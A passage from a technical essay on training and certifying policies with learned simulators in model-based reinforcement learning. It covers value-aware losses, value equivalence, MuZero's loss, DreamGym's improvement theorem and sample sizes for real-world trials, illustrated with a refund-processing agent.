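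Shang and colleagues used two of their models, Cosmos-Predict 2.5 and Ctrl-World, as test environments for five robot policies and checked the results against a conventional simulator. Cosmos-Predict 2.5 produced sharper images, but Ctrl-World predicted the path of the robot's arm more accurately, and the policies' success rates in it agreed better with those in the simulator. Both models overstated how often the policies succeeded.

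Other evidence favours visual accuracy. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses 324,000 hand-labelled simulated runs to compare automatic measures of video models with a score for how well each model evaluates robot policies in closed loop. Visual and geometric fidelity were the best predictors of that score. But the paper warns against judging a model by short videos alone and recommends long runs in unfamiliar conditions.

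Several developers report that policies' success rates in their own models closely follow real ones. The correlation was 0.995 for *DreamDojo* (2026) on one fruit-packing task, 0.88 for *PlayWorld* (2026) over 18 policies, and 0.95 for *ProWorld* (2026) over 12 combinations of policy and task. Ctrl-World reached only 0.33 on *ProWorld*'s test, although it had done well when Shang and colleagues tested it after further training on their benchmark's data. A high correlation on one set of tasks and policies may therefore not carry over to another.

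Simulated success rates can also correlate strongly with real ones and still be too high. On the line fitted to *ProWorld*'s results, a policy that always fails in reality has a simulated success rate of about 18%. Adding recorded failures to the training data lowered this to about 11%, but raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95. All these tests used policies that developers had chosen beforehand, so the results don't show how well the models would rank policies trained to score highly in those models.

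The model's training objective also matters. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares five video models on 17 robot tasks with three policies. These models refine each prediction over several sampling steps. With 2 steps instead of 10, simulated success rates matched real ones much less closely for models trained only to reconstruct images than for models trained to predict how the scene changes over time.

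### Capacity, data and coverage

Likelihood training does lead to good control when the model is rich enough and there is enough data. If the family of models contains the real environment and the data cover every state and action that a policy might need, the excess log loss falls to zero as the amount of data grows. The earlier bounds then imply that the policy loss also falls to zero, as long as the rewards are exact and the planner finds the best policy. On this view, objective mismatch results from a model that is too small, too little data, or data from the wrong states.

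Lambert and colleagues describe similar conditions in system identification, the long-established engineering practice of fitting a model to a machine before designing its controller. This practice assumes practically unlimited data from the whole range of states and actions, and a model that generalizes across that range. Reinforcement learning usually breaks these assumptions because it aims to learn from few trials and its data cluster around one task.

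Much of the evidence fits this view. The 11-bit example no longer holds once the model has a second parameter. When Zhang and colleagues increased the further training from 400 to 80,000 examples, success in object recognition rose from 56.8% to 61.0% with SVD and from 60.3% to 63.3% with the larger Wan2.1. *PlayWorld* found that rival models either fell back on familiar outcomes or generated unrealistic motion when a policy handled objects in ways rare in their training data.

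But the argument concerns the limit, and simulators in use may be far from it. Until a simulator meets the very strict accuracy requirements calculated earlier, reducing its log loss is only guaranteed to reduce the upper bound on the policy loss, and the actual loss can rise while the bound falls. This happened when Lambert and colleagues trained their cartpole models for too long, even though cartpole is one of the simplest control tasks and the models had data from its whole range.

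Extra data can even slow the agent's learning. This happened when Lambert and colleagues added up to 20,000 transitions from random actions to the cartpole data, because the model also had to fit states irrelevant to the task.

A language model that simulates refund claims has the same problem. If a screen has 500 tokens and one of them determines whether the payment went through, the other 499 make up nearly all of the training loss. The simulator can halve its average loss without predicting that one token any better. The company can check for this by measuring the loss on such tokens separately, using claims its current agent has handled.

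## Training simulators for decisions instead of prediction

To measure the loss on important tokens separately, the company must first know which tokens are important. The identity behind the simulation lemma suggests a more general approach. The transition error at state s and action a enters the identity only through

Σ_s′ (P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)) V(s′),

the change in the expected value of the next state when the simulator's probabilities replace the real ones. Probability misplaced between states of equal value has no effect on this sum. A developer can therefore train the simulator to make the sum small, without making the whole distribution accurate. This is called value-aware model learning.

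The two flawed refund simulators from the clock example show what changes.

| | Wrong about the clock | Wrong about one refund |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation error | 0.98 at every step | 0.05 at one step |
| Error in the expected value of the next state | 0 | 1.5 points at one step |
| Policy loss | 0 | 1 point |

Log loss strongly favoured the second simulator, but the value-aware error correctly favours the first.

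### Which value function?

The value-aware loss squares the sum above and averages it over the recorded states and actions. Choosing V is difficult because the identity holds when V is either the policy's real values, which are unknown, or its simulated values, which change whenever the simulator does. Both also depend on a policy that has not yet been learned.

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call it "an overkill" to fit the full distribution with a loss such as log loss. They guard against the unknown V by taking the worst case over a set F of value functions that the planner might use:

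min over P̂ of the average over (s, a) of max over V in F of | Σ_s′ (P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)) V(s′) |².

The choice of F determines how much of the environment the simulator must model accurately. If F contains only constant functions, every simulator has zero loss. If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1/(1−γ), the inner maximum is 1/(1−γ)² times the squared total variation distance, so a low loss again requires an accurate distribution. If F contains every function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the inner maximum is the squared Wasserstein distance. The loss is therefore useful only if the developer can rule out many value functions beforehand. The inner maximum is also hard to compute unless F has a simple form, such as linear functions.

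Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018), avoids the worst case by using the value functions that planning actually produces. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts from a rough estimate V₀ and repeatedly computes

V_{k+1}(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_k(s′) ].

The simulator only has to predict the expected value of V₀ at the next state for the developer to compute V₁ exactly. The developer fits a simulator for V₀, uses it to compute V₁, fits another for V₁, and so on. Each fit is an ordinary least-squares problem.

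With unlimited data, each fitted simulator is as good for its value function as any in the family, but the guarantee for the final policy is weak. At γ = 0.99, even with perfect coverage and exact calculations at every other step, the bound on the policy loss is about 19,600 times the largest average value error in any round. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 points requires an error below 0.00026 points. The bound depends on the horizon in the same way as the bounds for model-free value iteration that it generalizes.

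Early value-aware losses also brought little benefit with deep neural networks. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead keeps the squared prediction error but weights it more heavily in directions where the estimated value changes quickly. This avoids evaluating the value estimate at predicted states, where it may be unreliable.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when a simulator is good enough for a given use. Choose a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱. A simulator is value equivalent to the real environment for these sets if

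R^π + γP^πv = R̂^π + γP̂^πv for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

Both sides are Bellman updates, the basic calculation in planning. A planner that uses only these policies and functions gets the same results from the simulator as from the real environment.

The "Submit" button shows how different the two can be. The earlier simulator in the table is the one that overstated the agent's value by 0.7 points. The last simulator in the table is value equivalent for the agent's current policy.

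| Next screen | Points still to come | Live system | Earlier simulator | Value-equivalent simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 36 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.9615 |
| Error message | 30 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Time-out | 10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0385 |
| Expected points | | 35.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| Total variation error | | | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The value-equivalent simulator never shows an error message and times out almost twice as often as the live system, yet it gives the correct expected value.

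Each added function rules out some of these simulators, because it adds one equation for every state and action. With 1,000 states and two actions, the transition probabilities contain about 2 million free numbers. Matching ten independent functions gives only about 20,000 equations, while matching 1,000 independent functions leaves only the true probabilities.

Linear value functions make the requirement manageable. If the agent represents values as weighted sums of 50 fixed features of the state, the simulator only has to predict the average of each feature at the next state. Those 50 averages give the correct expected value at the next state for every value function the agent can represent.

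Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can fail to select a value-equivalent simulator even when the family contains one, as happened in the earlier 11-bit example. They compared the two training methods in two grid-based tasks and cartpole, training simulators of limited capacity on data from random actions. The value-equivalent approach generally led to better policies, especially when the simulator was small.

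### Approximate equivalence and policy loss

A learned simulator cannot be expected to achieve exact equivalence. Grimm, Barreto and Singh, in *Approximate Value Equivalence* (2022), allow each Bellman update to be wrong by up to ε points in any state. If 𝒱 contains the real value function of every policy under consideration, each policy's evaluation error is at most ε/(1−γ). If those policies also include both the real optimal policy and the simulator's optimal policy, the policy loss is, as before, at most twice the largest evaluation error.

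Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 points at γ = 0.99 requires ε = 0.025. The earlier limit on transition error, 1 in 3,960, ensures this accuracy, because moving 1/3,960 of the probability across the full 100-point range changes the update by 0.99 × 100/3,960 = 0.025. Value equivalence therefore requires the values to be just as accurate, but it lets the simulator ignore distinctions that don't affect them.

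The developer has only estimates of the value functions, and errors in those estimates weaken the guarantee. If each estimate is within η points of the real value function, the bound becomes

policy loss ≤ 2(ε + 2γ^k η)/(1−γ^k),

where ε is now the largest error after k successive Bellman updates, computed from the estimates. With ε = 0.01, η = 1 and k = 1, the bound is 398 points, although the value estimates are accurate to within 1% of the scale. Training over longer stretches reduces the weight of the estimates. With k = 50, their contribution falls to about 6 points. The simulator's own errors can add up over those 50 steps, but if each step contributes at most 0.01, they add only about 2 points to the bound.

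A low-capacity simulator may also do better with fewer functions to match. Grimm and colleagues trained simulators of different capacities in a four-room grid to match between 1 and 19 random functions. In some cases, a low-capacity simulator led to better policies when it matched a few functions closely than when it matched many roughly.

### When the reward or the policy changes

The value-equivalent simulator in the "Submit" example is correct only for the values in the table. If a new version of the agent earns 5 points after an error message instead of 30, its expected points after "Submit" fall to 33 in the live system but stay at 35 in the simulator. The simulator never shows error messages, so training in it cannot teach the agent to recover from them.

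Changing the reward can do similar damage. If the auditors start deducting 10 points for every error message, the old policy loses an average of 0.8 points in the live system but nothing in the simulator. By contrast, a simulator that predicts the screens accurately needs only a new reward function.

Training keeps changing the policy, so the developer usually has to refit a value-aware simulator during training, which is possible as long as they keep the original records. The developer can also prepare for changes by including value functions for other policies and rewards in 𝒱, but this uses some of the capacity saved by ignoring irrelevant details.

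### Merging states that behave alike

Bisimulation is a stricter condition that discards irrelevant details but keeps the probabilities of relevant events. It merges two states only if every action gives the same expected reward in both and leads to each group of merged states with the same probability. It therefore merges refund screens that differ only in the clock, but not a confirmation page and a time-out, even if some mixture of those two has the right average value.

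A simulator built on the merged states gives the correct value for every policy that ignores the discarded details. It also remains valid for a new reward that depends only on the merged state and the action. It fails if the company starts paying more for claims settled before noon, because the merged states don't include the time.

Many developers use an encoder to learn which screens to merge. The encoder is a network that turns each screen into a compact latent state, and a natural way to train it is to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Jiang explains that this can go wrong when outcomes are random. Because the encoder determines both the input and the target, training can reduce the loss by discarding information that is hard to predict.

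Suppose an agent opens a claim and learns whether it is domestic or foreign, which are equally likely. The agent then picks one of two forms. The right form succeeds 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%. The recorded agent picked forms at random.

| | Encoder keeps the claim type | Encoder discards it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when predicting the claim type | 0.69 nats | 0 |
| Loss when predicting success | 0.33 nats | 0.69 nats |
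| Total loss | 1.02 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Best possible success rate | 90% | 50% |

Both encoders can represent the reward exactly, because both distinguish success from failure on the last page. But training selects the encoder that makes a good policy impossible. To compare the encoders correctly, the developer would need to subtract the unavoidable randomness of each encoder's own target, but doesn't know how large it is. If the true latent dynamics are deterministic, that randomness is zero, and Jiang expects the method to work.

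### The loss used by MuZero

One way to avoid this problem is to train every candidate simulator to predict the same thing. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans with a learned simulator that predicts rewards, values and moves rather than the board. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) that MuZero's training minimizes an upper bound on a loss that measures how far the simulator's values for whole policies are from their real values. But minimizing the bound does not always minimize the loss.

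Jiang analyses a simplified version that predicts only rewards. It starts the simulator from a recorded state, replays the recorded actions and compares the predicted rewards with the recorded ones, without checking whether the simulated states are correct.

His counterexample has two steps. Whatever the agent does first, it reaches one of three states, where it chooses L or R and receives a reward.

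| State | Reward for L | Reward for R | Probability in the true model | Probability in the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The recorded agent chose actions at random. If a record shows action L, the real reward was 1 if the agent was in A and 0 if it was in C. The true model also draws A or C, but independently of the record, so its prediction is off by 1 half the time and its expected squared error is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts 1/2, so its squared error is always 1/4. The same is true for action R. Training therefore selects the wrong model, even with unlimited data.

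The best policy chooses L in A and R in C and earns 1. The wrong model assigns a value of 1/2 to every policy, including this one and the one that always makes the opposite choice and earns nothing.

Deterministic environments don't have this problem, but the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In Jiang's second example, only the last of H actions affects the real reward, which is 1 for L and 0 for R. The wrong model keeps a record of all previous actions and makes the same predictions, except that it gives a reward of 100 for choosing R all H times. With random actions, a recorded run exposes this error with probability 1/2^H. For H = 50, that is about once in 10¹⁵ runs.

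Fitting the states by maximum likelihood would expose the wrong model almost immediately, because that model predicts a different next state after the first R. Ordinary coverage is excellent, with a coverage ratio of at most 2 for every policy, but the reward-prediction loss needs records that cover whole sequences of actions. This requirement matters most with fixed records, because an agent that can collect more data would try the sequence of all Rs, earn nothing and correct the simulator.

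Both examples are worst cases. Jiang notes later work suggesting that the loss may be justified for linear control problems with Gaussian noise.

### Correcting the loss for random simulators

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that a similar flaw affects a whole family of value-aware losses, including those of MuZero and the iterative method. If the loss compares the value of one simulated next state with that of one recorded next state, its expected value is

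(difference between the expected values)² + variance of the simulated value + variance of the real value.

Because the middle term depends on the simulator and the last term does not, training favours simulators with too little randomness. In Jiang's first example, each variance contributes 1/4 to the true model's loss of 1/2, while the wrong model has no variance of its own.

Voelcker and colleagues draw at least two next states from the simulator for each recorded one, estimate the variance of their values and subtract it from the loss. This is possible because the simulator, unlike the live system, can generate any number of next states from the same starting point. In Jiang's example, the correction gives both models a loss of 1/4, so it removes the wrong model's advantage but doesn't identify the true one. A value function can distinguish them if it comes from a good policy. Under the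 best policy, A and C are worth 1 and B is worth 1/2, which exposes the wrong model, but under a random policy all three are worth 1/2, so the values can't reveal which model is wrong.

The correction does not fully fix MuZero's method of learning values, which trains the value estimate with the same loss. In the "Submit" button example, even a perfect simulator may sample a confirmation page when the record contains a time-out. Training then pulls the estimated value of the confirmation page towards the return that followed the time-out. If this were the only training signal, all three screens would get an estimated value of 35, and the agent would have no reason to avoid time-outs. With the correction, the average is right, but the values of individual screens can still be wrong. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend the corrected loss for the simulator and a standard method for the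 values.

They also prove that a simulator without randomness can be enough for a single step. If the states form a continuum and values change continuously across it, some state has exactly the average value of the possible outcomes, and the simulator can always predict that state. For "Submit", it would predict a state worth 35 points, which may not resemble any screen that can follow the click. They prove only that such a simulator exists, and it may be hard to learn. Language models generate random outputs, so developers who use them as simulators still need the correction.

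In tests on 1,000 small random problems, the corrected loss for the simulator gave the most accurate values except when the environment was nearly deterministic. In seven hard control tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, the correction clearly helped MuZero-style training on the humanoid tasks, but it made less difference on the dog tasks and when the loss trained only the simulator. A simulator without randomness performed best overall on the humanoid tasks.

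All these control experiments also trained the simulator to predict the next latent state. Without this extra loss, the iterative value-aware method was stable but achieved almost nothing on the humanoid tasks.

### One objective for simulator and policy

The methods so far still train the simulator and the policy on different objectives. *Mismatched No More* trains both to maximize the same lower bound on real return, so the two cooperate, unlike the opposing players in the game of Dann and colleagues. For strictly positive rewards, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that

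log V^π ≥ E_sim[ Σ_t γ^t ( (1−γ) log r_t + log(P/P̂) − (1−γ) log(1−γ) ) ].

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and P/P̂ is the real probability of the simulated transition divided by its probability in the simulator. The expectation is over simulated runs.

The proof starts by writing the real return as an average over simulated runs, with each run weighted by the ratio of its real to its simulated probability. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so taking logarithms gives a lower bound in which the weights become the terms log(P/P̂). This term is negative for a transition that is more likely in the simulator than in reality, so such a transition lowers the policy's score.

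The simulator that maximizes this bound is usually not the most accurate one. Suppose a task gives a single reward of either 1 or 0.01, with equal probability, so the real expected return is 0.505.

| | Accurate simulator | Simulator that maximizes the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reward of 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary simulated return | 0.505 | 0.99 |
| Lower bound on the real return | 0.10 | 0.505 |

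The second simulator is very optimistic, but the penalties exactly offset its optimism. In longer tasks, the bound can remain below the real return even after training. Eysenbach and colleagues give a more complicated bound that can close this gap. They also suggest that optimistic simulators may help the agent explore.

The developer needs the real transition probabilities to calculate the penalty. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio P/P̂ with a classifier trained to tell real transitions from simulated ones, and the theorem holds only if this classifier is optimal. Since the policy trains on the classifier's output, it can exploit the classifier's mistakes, just as it can exploit a bad uncertainty estimate. The logarithm also makes the bound useless for tasks where failure earns exactly zero, unless the developer changes the rewards. A practical algorithm loosely based on the bound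 performed about as well as earlier methods that learn a simulator, and better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

### One reward or many

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 46 papers on such methods and found that value equivalence was the most common approach. Tailoring a simulator to one reward makes it less useful to an agent planning for new goals and to designers examining the agent's decisions, two uses that the review lists as advantages of learning a simulator.

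An auditor can check an ordinary refund simulator by comparing its screens with those of the live system. If the simulator shows time-outs in 3.85% of cases and the live system shows them in 2%, the simulator is wrong. In a value-equivalent simulator, the same discrepancy may be harmless. The auditor has to check values instead, which is harder because they come from another learned network and depend on everything the agent does afterwards.

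The risk is greatest when the reward is learned. Suppose the company's reward network fails to penalize payments to the wrong person. The value function then assigns the same value to right and wrong payments, so a value-aware loss does not train the simulator to predict who gets the money. Correcting the reward later cannot restore this information. The flawed reward would also affect training in an accurate simulator, but an auditor could see the wrong payments there.

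For the refund company, value-aware training therefore makes most sense as an addition to ordinary prediction. The company can give extra weight to errors that change the estimated value, while still training the simulator to predict events that auditors need to see, such as payments, lockouts and error messages, whatever their current value. If the simulator is too small to predict everything, details such as the clock are the safest to leave out. A simulator built for one fixed task, such as a board game with known rules for winning, can leave out much more.

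## What a designer who trains on simulated reward can certify

The refund company now has an agent that scores well in the simulator, and it wants to know what return it can promise on live claims. Any of the earlier bounds would give a figure if the company knew the values of the terms, but most of them depend on situations the agent will encounter only after deployment.

### Which terms the company can measure

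| Term | Can the company measure it? | From what data | What it must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case transition error | No | Any test gives only a lower limit | The simulator is no worse in untested states |
| Average transition error | Between two limits, often far apart | Held-out records of one policy | The agent visits similar states |
| Coverage | Sometimes | Action probabilities of both policies | The simulator generalizes across transcripts |
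| Reward error | On average only | Live steps that auditors have scored | The reward model is as accurate on the agent's own steps |
| Value range | Yes | The scoring rules | For a range narrower than the full scale, that the simulated values are right |

No set of records can establish the worst-case transition error. If the company has a copy of the live system that it can reset, it can repeat one action from one state a thousand times to estimate the distribution of next states, but it can't do this for every possible transcript.

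Held-out records set limits on the average transition error, apart from sampling error. To get an upper limit, the company averages the probabilities that the simulator gave to the screens that actually came next, then subtracts that average from one. The result is at least as large as the average transition error, because the product of two probabilities never exceeds the smaller one. For the "Submit" button, the average is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.859, so the limit is 0.141, while the true error is 0.05. The method works for short, predictable outputs, but if a screen has 500 tokens and the simulator gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, the whole screen has a probability of 0.007 and the limit is 0.993.

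To find a lower limit on the average transition error, the company can train a classifier to tell real next screens from simulated ones. If the classifier is right on 60% of fresh examples, half of them real, that error is at least 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. This test can reveal a bad simulator but can't prove that a simulator is good, even if the classifier fails to tell the screens apart.

For full transcripts, the coverage ratio depends only on the two policies' action probabilities. The company knows these probabilities if an earlier agent produced the records, but not if its clerks did. The ratio is usually discouragingly large, like the 10¹⁵ in the earlier example.

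### Reward error needs real outcomes

An auditor reading a simulated claim can judge whether the agent was polite, but not whether the money reached the right person, because nobody was paid. When a reward depends on a real outcome like this, the company can check the simulator only on live claims.

Suppose the company draws one step at random from each of 2,950 live claims and compares the auditors' score with the simulator's. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded measurements is likely to fall from its expected value. By this inequality, the company knows the average difference per step to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, or to within 2.5 points over a 50-step claim. Overestimates and underestimates may cancel in this average, which is acceptable because they also cancel in the exact identity behind the simulation lemma.

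The figure holds only for whoever handled those claims, and the clerks' records may contain few of the steps a trained agent prefers. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, describe the same gap in retail. A retailer that sells out learns that customers wanted all its stock, but not whether they would have bought more. Parikh and colleagues prove that no one can detect a change in an action's outcome from data in which nobody takes that action.

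The company can therefore measure most of these terms for its trained agent only after the agent has handled live claims. By then it also has the agent's real returns and can average them to estimate the agent's value without using a bound.

### A theorem of real improvement

Developers of language-model agents sometimes claim a guarantee before any real trial. DreamGym, the system of Chen and colleagues, trains agents on transitions and rewards that a language model generates, and comes with a theorem about improvement in the real environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, an update from policy π to policy π′ satisfies

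J(π′) − J(π) ≥ G − 4γδ/(1−γ)³ − 2[ ε_R/(1−γ) + 2γε_P/(1−γ)² ].

J is a policy's expected real return. G is the simulator's estimate of the gain, computed on the simulated states that π visits. The second term penalizes large updates, where δ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The last term comes from applying the simulation lemma to both policies. Its transition part is twice as large as necessary because the proof omits the centring step. If G exceeds the sum of the two penalties, the update also raises the real return.

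At γ = 0.99, no policy can score more than 100 points. The term for the update exceeds 100 once δ passes 0.000025, and the transition part of the last term exceeds 100 once ε_P passes 0.0025. Chen and colleagues rely on a penalty in the training algorithm to keep δ small, but the penalty only discourages large changes and doesn't cap the largest one.

A developer can get a better bound from the first step of the proof, which needs neither G nor δ. The real gain is at least the simulated gain minus the evaluation errors of the two policies. The developer can measure the simulated gain by running both policies in the simulator. DreamGym's tasks give a single reward of 1 for success at the end of a run, and runs often last about ten steps. For a ten-step run, the earlier bound for a single final reward limits each evaluation error to at most 10ε_P + ε_R. A simulated gain of 20 percentage points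 would therefore guarantee a real gain if the rewards were exact and ε_P were below 0.01.

Nobody has shown that these conditions hold. Chen and colleagues state that both errors "can be made very small" with little training data, but they report measuring neither. They used the language model GPT-4o to grade 100 runs from 0 to 2 on consistency, diversity, informativeness and freedom from invented facts. A run could get full marks and still end with a reward the real website would not have given.

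The theorem also assumes a fixed simulator, but DreamGym's simulator looks up similar past runs before each prediction, and its store of runs grows as the agent trains. The simulated environment therefore changes along with the policy.

### Does the theorem support a loose simulator?

Chen and colleagues argue that an agent needs only experience that is varied, informative and causally sound, not a perfectly realistic environment. They say the theorem supports this because its error terms measure reward accuracy and "domain consistency" rather than strict fidelity.

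DreamGym replaces a page's HTML code with a short text that lists the page's contents, and the theorem compares the simulator with the real environment simplified in the same way. The theorem therefore justifies leaving out the code, without any loss, if the short text contains everything that affects later pages and rewards.

Within the simplified text, however, the theorem requires a near-perfect simulator, because ε_P is a worst-case total variation distance. One of the test environments, WebShop, is a mock online shop with 1.18 million products. If the shop always returns the same products for a given search, the transition error at that step is one minus the probability that the simulator lists exactly those products. A plausible list with one wrong item counts as completely wrong. The error is probably close to 1 for searches missing from the records, which would put ε_P close to 1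 as well and leave the theorem with no useful guarantee.

The results support the claim better than the theorem does. The table averages success rates over three language models and two reinforcement learning algorithms. The imitation figures are averages over the three models.

| Training | Real steps used by the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebArena (working websites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
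| Imitation of recorded runs | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Real environment only | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

On WebShop, agents trained only in DreamGym nearly matched those trained in the real environment. An agent can learn in simulation to refine a search or check a product's details, and these skills carry over even if the simulated products don't exist. On ALFWorld, training only in DreamGym did worse than real training in all six combinations of model and algorithm, and worse on average than imitation. Adding 5,000 real steps gave better results than real training alone in 15 of the 18 comparisons, so simulated training seems most useful as a first stage.

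The zero in the table excludes the data Chen and colleagues used to train the simulator, which was between 3,600 and 5,200 recorded runs per environment, or very roughly 36,000 to 52,000 steps. The WebArena comparison also favours DreamGym, because the team could run only four real sessions at a time and the benchmark scored some runs wrongly. In their text, they describe success rates above 30% on WebArena, but DreamGym's rates in their own table are between 9.1% and 14.5%, so the 30% fits only as a relative improvement over the baselines.

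These success rates come from running the finished agents in the target environments. The evidence that an agent works is therefore a set of real trials, and its strength does not depend on the theorem.

### Certification by real trials

The company can do the same with its refund agent. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and it averages n independent runs of a fixed policy, Hoeffding's inequality gives

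probability that the average is off by e or more ≤ 2·exp(−2ne²).

Setting the right side to 0.05 and e to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 738 runs. In the refund task, where returns range from 0 to 50, the agent's average return over 738 live claims is within 2.5 points of its true value with 95% confidence. To get the same assurance from the standard simulation lemma with exact rewards, the company would have to know that the transition error is below 1 in 490 at every state and action.

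The number of runs doesn't depend on the length of the task, the number of states or the quality of the simulator used to train the policy.

The company must choose the policy before the test. If it tests 100 candidates and keeps the one with the best average, luck inflates the winner's score, as it does in a simulator. Allowing for this takes about 1,660 runs for each candidate, or 166,000 in total. The company can instead choose one candidate by simulated score and test only that one on 738 fresh claims. A learned selector such as ForeCritic could also narrow the field, but its accuracy on past choices doesn't certify its next one.

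The company can use real trials to compare the agent with its clerks, though not to measure the policy loss. With about 880 claims for each, both averages are within 2.5 points of their true values with 95% confidence, so a lead of more than 5 points for the agent shows that it is better.

For many companies, 738 claims is a small number. The same test on a robot that needs ten minutes per run takes about 123 hours. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and an error of 0.01 instead of 0.05 requires about 18,400 runs.

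Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the agent pays the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 claims. It needs about 30,000 live claims with no wrong payments, and the test exposes a bad agent only when that agent pays the wrong person. Penalizing wrong payments in the reward doesn't avoid the problem. If one wrong payment per claim is possible and deducts 100 points, returns span about 150 points instead of 50. Estimating the average return to within 2.5 points then takes nine times as many runs, about 6,600.

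Trials are also unsuitable when the environment can't return to its earlier state. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes an item on a real website. A clerk could approve each irreversible action during the test, but the test would measure the agent and the clerk together.

Finally, a trial certifies only the policy it tested, under the conditions at the time. If the company retrains the agent or the mix of claims changes, the old average no longer applies.

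### Learning in the simulator how to explore

A simulator that is too inaccurate to certify a policy may still reduce the amount of real-world data needed to learn one. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that exploring a task usually takes less precision than completing it. A robot arm trained in a poor simulator may fail to push a puck to its target, but it can still reach the puck and move it around, which produces useful data.

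Wagenmaker and colleagues assume that the simulator and the real environment have the same known rewards, and that their transition probabilities differ by at most ε_sim in total variation. If the developer deploys the simulator's best policy, a version of the simulation lemma limits the loss in real return to 2H²ε_sim over H steps. The developer could try to improve that policy by adding random actions to it and learning from the results. But they construct tasks in which the number of real runs this takes grows like 2^H.

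Their alternative has four steps:

1. In the simulator, train a set of policies that between them reach every kind of situation.
2. In the real environment, follow one of these policies up to some step, then act at random for the rest of the run. Repeat this for every possible switching step.
3. Use the real data to estimate the value of each action, working backwards from the last step, and derive a policy from the estimates.
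4. Test this policy and the simulator's best policy in the real environment, and keep the better one.

The random actions in the second step are essential because policies that cover the simulator well may miss important parts of the real environment. If the simulator is accurate enough, these policies still come within a few steps of every relevant state, and random actions can cover that short distance efficiently.

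The guarantee applies if ε_sim ≤ λ/(64dHA³), where A is the number of actions and d is the number of features whose weighted sums give the transition probabilities. λ measures how easily the simulator's policies can reach all combinations of features. The number of real runs needed to reduce the policy loss to ε then grows like d²H¹⁶/ε⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is polynomial in H instead of exponential. ε can be far smaller than the loss from deploying the simulator's policy directly.

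The condition on ε_sim is so strict that it leaves little room for improvement. Since λ cannot exceed 1/d, a task with at least two features and two actions meets the condition only if 2H²ε_sim is at most H/1,024. For the refund task, the simulator's best policy would then be within 0.05 points of the best possible, on a scale of 50. With d = 2, the formula gives about 10³⁸ as the number of real runs needed to improve on that policy. The theorem shows that a simulator can change how the difficulty grows with the horizon, but its constants are useless for planning.

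The robot experiment is more encouraging. Wagenmaker and colleagues used a looser version of the method, which trains several policies together and gives them extra reward for behaving differently from one another. A robot arm that learned from the resulting data pushed the puck successfully in all six real trials, while direct transfer failed every time. Six successes in six trials is still compatible with a true success rate of about 61%.

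A developer can run the method without knowing ε_sim or λ, but can't tell whether the guarantee applies without them. The evidence for the final policy comes from the fourth step, which uses half of the real runs. The second step is the obstacle for the refund company, because it would have an agent press buttons at random on customers' claims.

### Planning experiments with an inaccurate simulator

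The company can also keep its present policy for most claims and use the simulator to decide which departures from it are worth trying. Parikh and colleagues study this for an operator of many similar units, such as shops or vending machines. In their setting, the simulator was accurate for the historical data, but a hidden variable, such as demand, has since drifted.

They compare four strategies by how much simulated loss each one allows:

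| Allowed simulated loss | Strategy |
|---|---|
| Zero, without updating the simulator | Keep following the simulator's best policy |
| Zero, with regular updates | Refit the simulator to data from the current policy |
| A fixed budget | Try other actions at random on a sample of units for a set period |
| Unlimited | Explore on all units for as long as the system runs |

The operator estimates an experiment's loss of return by running the current policy in the updated simulator twice, with and without the planned departures. The difference in return between the two runs must stay within the budget. The expected real loss is then at most the budget plus a term proportional to the simulator's errors at the tested states and actions.

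In the earlier example, asking for a receipt led to 28 more points and an immediate refund to 27. Suppose the simulator now has both values right, so the agent always asks for a receipt. The company could try immediate refunds on a random half of 200 claims. In the simulator, this loses about 100 points, 1 for each immediate refund. If the probability of a locked account has since risen from 10% to 30%, an immediate refund leads to only 21 points, and the experiment loses about 700. If lockouts have stopped, an immediate refund leads to 30 points, so the experiment gains about 200 points and the company learns how to gain 2 more on every later claim.

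Refitting the simulator to the agent's own data would not reveal either change, because the agent never gives immediate refunds. Parikh and colleagues show that if the model learns each state and action separately, its estimate for an untried action stays at the old value indefinitely. The total loss compared with the best fixed policy can then grow with the square of the time the system runs.

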